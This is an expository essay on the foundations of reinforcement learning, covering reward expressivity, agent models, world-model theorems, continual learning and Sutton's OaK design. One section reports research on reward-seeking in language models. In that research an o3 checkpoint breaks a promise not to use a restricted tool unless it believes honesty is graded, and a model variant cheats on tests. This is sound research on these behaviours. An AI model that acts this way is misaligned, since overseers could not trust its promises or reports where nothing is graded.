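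Several rewards can express more than one can if the rule for combining them breaks an axiom. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards picks out exactly that set. In the dinner example, one reward could count fish and another pasta, and each total would have to reach at least 4.7. Both acceptable policies pass, with totals of 5.26 and 4.74, while fish every day fails, with totals of 10 and 0. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose the dish also passes, with an average total of 5 for each dish, even though it repeats the last dish half the time. Miura's result does not rule this out because it covers only deterministic policies.

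### Other ways to state a goal

Even when a suitable reward exists, people may not be able to find it. Littman and colleagues, whom Abel and colleagues quote, remarked on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Reward is also used both to define the task and to guide learning along the way, and a reward that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other.

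In one experiment, Abel and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid with a flag and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They wanted the agent to be very cautious beside the fire. With the usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, an agent using Q-learning came close to the behaviour they wanted but didn't match it exactly. Their algorithm computed the other reward from the acceptable policies, which they had to know beforehand. With that reward, the agent quickly learned exactly the right behaviour.

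**Comparisons** are often easier to make than numbers. A person can look at two answers from a chatbot and say which is better without scoring either. The usual way to use these judgements is to fit a reward model, for example with

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B, the formula predicts a 73% chance that A is preferred. This changes how the designer communicates the goal, but the agent still maximises a number, and the axioms still apply. If three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these rankings best when all three answers have the same reward, which predicts an even split for each pair.

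**Constraints** set limits instead of prices. For example, a taxi company might want as much profit as possible while keeping the average risk at or below 1:

| Plan | Profit | Risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Drive recklessly | 9 | 2 | No |
| Drive normally half the time, park otherwise | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Drive recklessly half the time, park otherwise | 4.5 | 1 | Yes |

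Normal driving ranks above reckless driving, which exceeds the limit. But if the taxi is parked half the time, reckless driving stays within the limit and ranks above normal driving. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can produce this ranking of all four plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their account of goals doesn't cover constrained problems.

Maximizing a reward can still select the company's best plan. If the reward subtracts 4.5 for each unit of risk, normal driving scores 0.5, the mixture of normal driving and parking scores 0.25, and the other two score 0. The constraint's full ranking is also rather odd, since spending time in the car park lets a driver be reckless later. A company that noticed this would probably want to limit the risk on every trip instead of the average risk.

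**Logical goals** describe what must happen and in what order, such as "go to the kitchen, then the lab, and never enter the stairwell". A program can track progress through a few stages (kitchen not yet visited, kitchen visited, finished, failed) and give a reward of 1 on finishing. Without discounting, the expected reward is then the probability of success. The designer doesn't have to make up relative values for different outcomes, and the stages show exactly what the agent has to remember. Logic is less useful when the goal is a matter of degree, as with collecting cans.

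Comparisons and logical formulas are therefore mostly better ways for people to arrive at a reward, while constraints can express rankings that no reward matches. A designer who only needs the agent to behave well may care only about the top of the ranking, but someone describing the agent's goals would also care about the rest, because it determines what the agent does when its first choice is unavailable.

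### Whether trained systems pursue reward

So far the reward has been Alice's way of describing what she wants. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume Bob ends up wanting the reward. Turner was writing about methods that adjust a policy directly, where the reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to an action. The finished policy need not represent reward at all.

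MENACE, the matchbox machine, shows how reward can shape behaviour without becoming the goal. Its operator added beads after a win, but no bead represented winning, and the machine had no mechanism for seeking beads. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. Reward may have produced that habit, but the AI is responding to trash rather than seeking reward.

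The argument is weaker for an agent that chooses actions by predicting their reward. Q-learning predicts reward explicitly, and the can robot that jams its counter predicts it using a model of the world. Turner also allowed that a policy could come to seek reward if thoughts about reward occurred during training and led to higher scores. This could never happen in a matchbox, but it might in a language model, which has read a great deal about training, tests and graders before its RL begins.

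Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for it in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary behaviour cannot reveal this, because a model that wants to satisfy the grader and one that wants to help the user do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helping. So the researchers changed what the models believed:

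1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without stating the preferences in the prompt.
4. They measured how far the behaviour of the two copies differed in the direction the grader was supposed to favour.

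The opposing party is essential because, if the documents said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a helpful model might infer that users like it too. This confusion made the results of early trials useless.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The researchers used two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

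| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before any of this extra training, so the documents did not teach it to. It mostly stopped when it believed that honesty would score better. Its honesty depended on the grader, which is worrying for anyone who plans to use it where nothing is graded.

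To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests, and 33 for the ordinary version. During o3's training, the gap in coding style tended to grow when the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little otherwise.

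The summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from cheating. A model may skip every difficult test out of habit, without any thought of a grader, as in the kind of case Turner described. A reward-seeker may also behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour will be rewarded.

These results refute the idea that RL never produces systems that aim at reward, but not Turner's narrower point that it doesn't have to. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the test and on how well the model absorbed the false documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. That was one person's project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that training on reward doesn't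 automatically produce reward-seeking.

Researchers have begun to ask which conditions produce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that splits the change in a trait during training into the separate pressures behind it. Biologists use a similar tool, the Price equation, for evolution. In its simplest form,

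change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers mention a grader, and those answers get an average reward of 0.8 while the rest get 0.6. The covariance between mentioning a grader and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.7. Selection in proportion to reward would therefore raise the share of answers that mention a grader by 0.05/0.7, from 50% to about 57%. The share would rise even if something else about those answers caused the higher reward.

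*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a language model as it learned to solve school math problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction training moved it, but not with the exact amount. This fits Turner's picture well. Training strengthens whatever correlates with reward, and a desire for reward is only one of the things that might correlate with it.

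Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* agrees with this prediction. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only there, while the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards is reinforced in all of them, so it can overtake the trick even if it starts out much rarer.

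However, "do what the user wants" also works in many environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that motivations close to reward-seeking may be just as plausible, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model might please its grader only to protect some other aim. Variety alone does not favor one strategy over another when both earn the same reward. Doing what the user wants earns less reward only where the grader rewards something else, so the number of mistakes graders make during training may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

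## What an agent is, and whether its learning ends

Whether a trained model seeks reward is a question about the inside of an agent, but RL's standard mathematics mostly describes environments. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this imbalance the first of their three "dogmas", a word they borrowed from an essay by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They point out that researchers have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), but no standard model of an agent.

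A popular algorithm such as Q-learning is too specific to fill the gap. An MDP leaves the states, actions, probabilities and rewards open, so it can describe the can robot's office, a game of chess or Howard's taxi driver. Q-learning leaves much less open. It keeps one estimate for each action in each state, corrects the estimates by one rule and never plans ahead. MENACE, the General Problem Solver and a rat in a maze are not special cases of Q-learning, so a theorem about Q-learning doesn't apply to them. Abel and colleagues also mention a practical consequence of the gap, which is that the field struggles even to define the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents.

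The agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived to its next action, covers every agent but describes only behaviour. A counterpart to the MDP would have to cover many agent designs and still be specific enough to support theorems about what goes on inside them.

### AIXI, an agent without limits

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is the most ambitious candidate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the theory behind it complete, because it defines the agent fully and leaves no gaps to fill in later. The definition fits on one line:

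aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the present step and m is the last step that counts. It is easiest to read from the right:

1. Each q is a computer program that could be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, including all those received so far.
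2. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore count for more, but AIXI never discards a complicated one that fits.
3. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m.
4. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and choose the best action at every step.

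Suppose only two programs, of ten and twelve bits, fit everything the can robot has seen. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer, so it gets 80% of the total. Suppose also that only the next step counts, and that searching earns 2 under the shorter program and −3 under the longer. Searching is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. If waiting earns 1 under both programs, the two actions tie.

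In reality, infinitely many programs fit, and some of them run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have produced their next output so far, but it can never determine how much weight is still missing.

Many quantities of this kind can still be approximated by a procedure that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI's choice of action cannot be approximated this way. One reason is that if searching and waiting are worth exactly the same, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other forever. They showed that the answer does settle if the agent accepts any action within a small margin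 of the best and if one also changes how AIXI's value function treats an infinite future.

Rough approximations of AIXI can run on real computers. According to Hutter, one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. But AIXI's emphasis is odd for a model of agents, since most of its formula describes possible environments and little more than the word "max" represents the agent. A real agent has to leave out nearly everything, but AIXI has no memory limit or deadline, so its formula doesn't show what a limited agent should leave out.

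### Sutton's four components

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, approached the problem from the other side, by asking which parts of an agent researchers in different fields already agree on. He named four:

| Component | What it does | Related ideas elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Condenses past observations and actions into a summary, the subjective state | State estimation in control theory |
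| Reactive policy | Quickly turns that state into an action | Stimulus–response associations in psychology |
| Value function | Predicts the reward to come | Cost-to-go in operations research, utility in economics |
| Transition model | Predicts the state that an action would lead to | Cognitive maps in psychology |

The agent plans by predicting the results of actions with the transition model, evaluating those results with the value function, and then adjusting the policy. Sutton also linked the value function to neuroscience, where researchers interpret bursts of dopamine as a signal that a prediction of reward was wrong.

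He included only ideas that matter to many or all of the fields, and left out anything specific to our world, such as vision, three-dimensional space, language or other agents. Wooldridge and Jennings, by contrast, had included communication in their definition of an agent.

Some of the correspondences are loose. Sutton acknowledges that utility functions first appeared in economics as inputs that described consumers' preferences, which makes them more like rewards than like value functions, which an RL agent has to work out from rewards. He also acknowledges that few agents have fully developed versions of all four components, and that his account leaves out exploration and curiosity and describes learning only for the policy. Unlike the MDP, the common model has no equations, so it helps researchers from different fields talk to each other but doesn't yet allow them to prove anything.

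### Does an agent need a model of the world?

Sutton included the transition model because several fields use one, which doesn't show that an agent needs it. Rodney Brooks thought a robot could do without one. Ashby and Roger Conant had argued the opposite in 1970, with a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this theorem shows only that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state would also count as a model.

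They proved a stronger result under the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then the lab", or a choice between several sequences.
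- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.
- The agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can then work out the probability P of any transition in its environment, with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a search drains the can robot's battery from high to low 20% of the time, and we want to infer that figure from the robot's choices. The robot can wait first, and then succeed if the next 50 searches on a high battery drain it at most k times. Or it can search first, and then succeed if the following 50 drain it more than k times. A competent robot starts with the action tied to the more likely outcome. As we raise k from zero, it switches from searching first to waiting first at k = 10, so we estimate the probability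 as 10/50, or 20%.

If P is 0.2 and the agent always does as well as possible, the formula limits the error to 0.057 when n is 101 and to 0.0057 when n is 10,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit is 0.08 when n is 101. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that violated the third assumption by completely failing at some goals.

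Agents that care only about the very next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent provide no useful information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to agents that don't see the full state. For agents that act at random, the guarantee holds only if their success rate is more than half the best possible.

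Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model of the world. This conclusion depends on a broad meaning of "model". They proved that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is surprisingly ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorem is also compatible with Brooks's robot Herbert, because Herbert only collected cans and would have failed at almost any other goal.

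In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that copes with a large enough range of changes to its environment, rather than to its goal, must have learned which things cause which. Their proof applies to tasks like classification, where the decision doesn't affect the environment, so it leaves out MDPs. Still, both theorems hold whatever the agent's internal design, which makes them examples of the general laws about agents that Abel and colleagues hope to find.

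### Agents with a fixed amount of memory

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, start from the limits that AIXI lacks. Their agent has a fixed amount of memory and computing time per step, so it cannot keep rereading its whole history. It keeps only an agent state, which it updates by a rule:

new agent state = f(old agent state, latest action, latest observation, random number)

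This state has three parts: the agent's current situation, its knowledge of the environment, and anything unrelated to the environment, such as a clock. If the can robot uses Q-learning, its situation is a "high" or "low" battery, its knowledge is five estimates (two for high and three for low), and it may need a clock to reduce its step size.

One of their examples shows how little an agent may need to remember. A service station earns $1 from each customer who arrives. Fast service costs $0.50 per time step and always finishes within one step, while slow service is free and has a one-half probability of finishing in any given step. Customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent records its situation in a single bit, which shows whether a customer is present.

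The best policy is always to serve fast, which earns $0.50 per step. An agent that assumes a fixed arrival rate sees no reason to pay for speed, and neither does one that tries fast service only occasionally. If it serves fast 10% of the time, a customer has a 55% chance of leaving after one step, so the chance that the last dozen customers all left after one step is 0.55¹², or less than 0.1%. The station's reputation therefore stays bad, and speed seems a waste of money. Dong and colleagues' agent uses a version of Q-learning that starts with optimistic estimates, so it keeps trying options it knows little about. It eventually learned that faster service brings in more customers, although it had no record of the last dozen waits.

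They proved that the time this agent needs to approach its final performance depends on the size of the agent's state and on how long it takes to judge the best policy the agent can represent, not on how complex the environment is. How far the final performance falls short depends on how much the agent's simplified view of its situation distorts its predictions. But the designer chooses that view, and the agent cannot improve it.

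### Agents as systems that would adapt

None of these models excludes a thermostat, since its dial setting and temperature reading can serve as an agent state. *Discovering Agents* does exclude it, by testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The paper illustrates the test with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

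Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If we then put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a real mouse starts going left once it finds out. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have got just as much cheese before the change, but it keeps going right afterwards, so it isn't an agent.

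The same test is awkward for RL because it leads Kenton and colleagues to count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. Once training has finished and the policy is frozen, the policy generally won't change if its actions begin to have different effects. A frozen policy with a memory can be an exception, because when a door no longer opens, it may try another within the same task.

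*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test because its result can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues' diagrams include extra variables for the rules that other variables follow. Without them, a diagram of the mouse's situation describes the same facts, but the algorithm no longer finds an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. This doubt is close to the argument that agency depends on a frame.

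Of these candidates, the bounded agent state comes closest to being a counterpart of the MDP. It is a template that can be filled in for different agents, it covers machines that people can build, and researchers have already used it to prove theorems. The causal definition is better at excluding things that aren't agents, but it doesn't describe what is inside an agent. It also makes continued learning part of what an agent is, whereas standard RL treats learning as something that ends.

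### Learning as finding a solution

The second dogma is the assumption that an agent learns until it has solved its task and can then stop. The assumption suits MDPs with finitely many states and actions, because every such MDP has a best policy that never needs to change. It works for Go, whose rules stay the same, but an agent in a changing world must keep learning.

Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 for 100 trials and then 0. Ten trials after the change, a learner that averages all its rewards still estimates the button's value at 100/110 ≈ 0.91. A second learner has the same estimate of 1 at the change but moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reward, so after ten trials its estimate has fallen to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If another button always gives 0.5, the second learner switches to it after seven unrewarded presses, while the first takes about a hundred.

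The faster learner's estimate never settles, though. If a button gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the plain average of the rewards is typically within 0.02 of the truth after 1,000 presses, while an estimate with a fixed step size of 0.1 keeps fluctuating by about 0.11. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the step size shrinks, so the guarantee suits a world that stays the same.

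Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, defined the alternative as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. They made this precise as follows:

1. Choose a set of basic strategies, called a basis. It might contain every setting of a neural network's weights.
2. Describe an agent as something that switches between these strategies in response to its experience.
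3. The agent is a continual learner if it never settles on one strategy for good.
4. The problem is one of continual RL if every optimal agent is a continual learner.

They tested two versions of Q-learning in an environment made up of ten MDPs, with a 0.1% chance of switching from one to another at each step. The version with a fixed step size of 0.1 earned more reward than the one whose step size shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

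The definition's weakness is that whether an agent counts as learning depends on the basis. In the button example, an agent that presses the first button 100 times and then changes to the second has switched between two strategies. If the basis includes "press the first button 100 times, then the second", the same agent follows one strategy and learns nothing. Even a thermostat counts as a continual learner relative to the basis "always on" and "always off", because it never stops switching between them.

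Abel and colleagues prove that changing the basis can turn almost any continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that designers don't choose a basis arbitrarily, because it reflects the network they are able to build. That is a fair defence for engineers, but it is less help to a scientist studying an animal, or a language model that somebody else built. A language model with frozen weights has stopped learning if the basis consists of settings of the weights, but it may still change its behaviour in response to what it read earlier in a conversation.

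### The big world hypothesis

Even in a world that never changes, an agent may have to keep learning if the world is too big for it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this the big world hypothesis. In the version Javed presented in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy.

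A delivery robot in a town of 1,000 streets might have only enough memory for a map of ten. If it stops learning after the first ten, its map will be useless almost everywhere, but if it replaces the map as it moves from one district to the next, it will nearly always have the streets it needs. Even though the town stays the same, the robot does best by learning and forgetting for as long as it works.

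Adding memory may not solve the robot's problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models trained in different ways converge on the same picture of reality. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained in good enough simulations could already know how to act in the real world. But more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so the world it has to deal with grows too.

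Another reply is that the agent and its computer are part of the world. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which this limits an agent whatever its capacity, because a world that contains a bigger agent is itself bigger. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents cannot hold a full model of a world that includes them. The argument rules out a complete model, but it doesn't show that the missing parts matter for any given task.

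The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a household robot than for a chess program. So far it rests more on argument than on measurement. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) presents the lack of a suitable simulated world as a scientific challenge for the field.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that should never stop learning needs a network that can keep learning, and standard deep networks often can't. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

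The network got worse at learning new skills, which is different from the better-known problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Dohare and colleagues kept the network learning with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random values. In 2025 Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that resetting single connections works better than resetting whole units in some networks, such as small ones.

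In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton makes the broader claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured how well networks learned each new task, not how much they remembered of the old ones.

### Progress without a finishing line

If no policy is best forever, it is unclear how to measure an agent's progress. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent missed by not following the best policy from the start. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that four foundations of RL conflict with continual learning: MDPs, optimal policies, expected total reward as the measure of success, and test environments that restart. Each supports the others, so replacing one at a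 time is difficult.

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues raise the question of evaluation but leave it open. Without an answer, a researcher could call almost any change in behaviour "adaptation".

Chess suggests that agents can be compared without knowing the best possible behavior. Nobody knows the best way to play, yet ratings based on games between players show clearly that programs have improved. Similarly, if two continual learners run in the same environment, the one that gets more reward per step is better there. This comparison cannot show how much better either could have been. It is also less informative when the agents' choices lead them to different parts of a large world, because the one with less reward may have ended up somewhere harder.

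Dong and colleagues offer a partial solution by comparing their agent with a chosen set of policies instead of the best one. Over time, the agent does well against policies that take longer and longer to judge. Bowling and Elelimy favour hindsight rationality, a standard from game theory based on whether an agent would have done better by changing its past choices in some systematic way. Neither standard requires an overall optimum, but someone has to choose the policies or changes to compare with, and researchers have not agreed on these choices.

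### OaK, a proposal for a whole agent

OaK ("options and knowledge") is Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning. It extends his common model by letting the agent set tasks for itself, an ability he had left out because too few researchers valued it. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* had already moved toward this by giving an agent several policies, each with its own value function.

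Suppose the can robot also has to learn how to drive. In outline, an OaK agent would do the following, with all the steps running at the same time for as long as it exists:

1. It learns a policy and a value function for its ordinary reward.
2. It builds features out of its experience. A feature is something it can detect about its situation, such as being at the kitchen door.
3. It picks the features that seem most useful and sets itself a subproblem for each one, such as getting to the kitchen door.
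4. It learns an option that solves each subproblem. Options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced, are ways of behaving that come with a rule for when to stop.
5. It learns to predict the result of each option, including where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
6. It plans with these predictions, in jumps from the end of one option to the end of the next.
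7. It keeps the features and options that turn out to help, drops the others, and builds new features from the ones it has kept.

The jumps make long plans possible. If the robot chooses among four motor commands at each of 60 time steps, a trip has 4⁶⁰ possible sequences, a 37-digit number. If it chooses among five options instead, and the trip takes three in sequence, it has only 5³ = 125 plans to consider.

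Sutton therefore wants more from a world model than the step-by-step probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover. In a talk in Shanghai in July 2026, he criticised the industry for building world models as low-level physics simulators (Hu, 2026, *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*). He said a model should predict, for example, whether someone would be happy after accepting a certain job. One can in principle calculate the result of an option from single-step probabilities, but in practice that means simulating every step of the trip, which the jumps are meant to avoid.

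Several parts of OaK exist separately. Researchers have trained agents to learn options, predict their results and plan with learned models. But every step relies on networks that keep learning without losing their plasticity or old skills, and methods for achieving this have worked mainly in experiments much smaller than OaK would require. The second and third steps are harder still, because nobody has a dependable way for an agent to invent good features and judge which are worth pursuing. Designers still do this for most RL agents. Sutton acknowledged in the same talk that nobody can build OaK yet. That month, he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to try.

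## Whether reinforcement learning can be a complete paradigm for research on intelligence

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab on the belief that a machine can acquire intelligence from its own experience of acting. A researcher could think this a poor way to build AI and still think RL the right framework for studying agents. People who call RL "enough" for intelligence may mean any of the following:

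- The description claim: the agent–environment loop can describe any intelligent system.
- The reward claim: an agent that maximised reward in a rich enough environment would have every ability that people count as intelligence.
- The method claim: RL methods, which learn from the agent's own trials, are the best way to build intelligent machines.

One of these claims can be true when the others are false. The can robot fits the loop even if someone calculates its policy from the table and the robot never learns. An engineer can tune a chatbot with RL because it works, without having a view on where intelligence comes from.

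### Who holds which claim

Abel and colleagues make the description claim in a form that no longer requires MDPs, final solutions or rewards. They take the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for the values, methods and commitments that scientists share while solving puzzles and rethink during a revolution. They say AI has gone through several paradigms since 1956, including symbolic AI, knowledge-based systems and, most recently, deep learning and language models. They think the field needs a better framework because today's systems have "hopelessly outpaced our best scientific theories". They also cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who wants psychology to centre on agency as biology centres on life.

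Kuhn's concept of a paradigm does not fit the proposal well. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm wins people over with an achievement they can copy, such as Newton's mechanics, and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. Abel and colleagues instead propose RL as a paradigm because of its scope. RL has such achievements, including temporal-difference learning and the programs that mastered Go, but they all came from the commitments that Abel and colleagues want to relax. Their proposal looks more like a new paradigm that keeps RL's diagram and name.

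*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It separately conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments would develop these abilities in practice. The paper states that it examines only the problem an agent has to solve, not the nature of the agent. This is the habit Abel and colleagues criticise, so the boldest statement of RL's ambitions contributes little to a science of agents.

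Sutton is the best-known supporter of the method claim, but his most famous essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), supports search and learning in general, and RL only as one kind of learning. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue won at chess by search, with hardly any learning, and the successes in speech and vision came mostly from supervised learning.

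Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made the narrower claim, predicting that agents would soon learn mainly from data they generate by acting, and that the amount of this data would far exceed everything people have written. In talks in 2025 and 2026, Sutton has also defined intelligence as achieving goals by adapting behaviour. That makes the method claim partly true by definition, because a system that has stopped learning would not count as intelligent, whatever it can do.

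### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody has set out the whole case for completeness in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. We can model anything with this ability as an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment.
3. A reward can express the agent's goal.
4. In a rich enough environment, collecting as much reward as possible takes perception, memory, language and all the other abilities that people count as intelligence.
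5. Trial and error is the most general way of learning to collect reward, and it gains most from extra computing power.

The description claim follows from premises 1 and 2, the reward claim from premises 1 through 4, and the method claim from premises 1 through 5. Some goals violate the axioms they must satisfy to be expressed as a reward. This barely weakens the reward claim, which needs only one goal that a reward can express and that takes every ability to achieve.

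The premise about rich environments is the new part of the argument. Silver and colleagues imagine a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it must recognise and handle nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Their most extreme example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. It might learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. They conclude that almost any reward would produce intelligence if the environment is complicated enough.

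That conclusion also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector can gather 100 pebbles a day alone. It could instead spend 50 days learning a language, gathering nothing, and then persuade people to bring it 1,000 a day.

| Discount rate per day | Return from working alone | Return from learning the language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 52 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 60,500 |

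With a discount rate of 0.9, a perfect maximiser never learns to talk, even on a beach full of willing helpers, because language is worth learning only when the rate is above about 0.955. A rich world and a simple reward are therefore not enough for an agent to learn language without a long horizon. But a long horizon makes trial and error harder, since the reward for the first day's lesson arrives seven weeks later.

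### Whether anyone could refute it

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply by Herbert Roitblat, calls Silver and colleagues' reward claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Roitblat objects that they offer no specific evidence and only repeat that known abilities are consistent with maximising reward.

Part of this criticism is unfair. Silver and colleagues point out that any behaviour can trivially be produced by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding each correct sentence. They claim that abilities appear without being rewarded directly, and Go provides a test. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, received a reward of 0 until the end of a game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still discovered new openings and learned to weigh territory against influence.

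A successful test could support the reward claim, but Roitblat is right that a failed one would hardly count against it. If an agent spent years in a rich simulated world and never developed language, a defender could answer that the world was too simple or the agent too weak, and Silver and colleagues explicitly allow for algorithms nobody has discovered yet. A McGill University course presents the paper as a thought experiment, which seems the right way to read it.

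The description claim is even harder to refute, because the agent–environment loop describes thermostats and corporations as well as squirrels. Abel and colleagues compare the reward hypothesis with the Church–Turing thesis, which frames the theory of computation although nobody can prove it. The case for such a framework has to rest on its usefulness. The theorem that general agents contain models of their world is a good sign, because its proof depends on the loop and its result surprised people.

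### Whether it revives behaviourism

The claim that reward is enough for language invites comparison with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain speech as a product of reinforcement in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of the book is usually credited with helping to end behaviourism's dominance.

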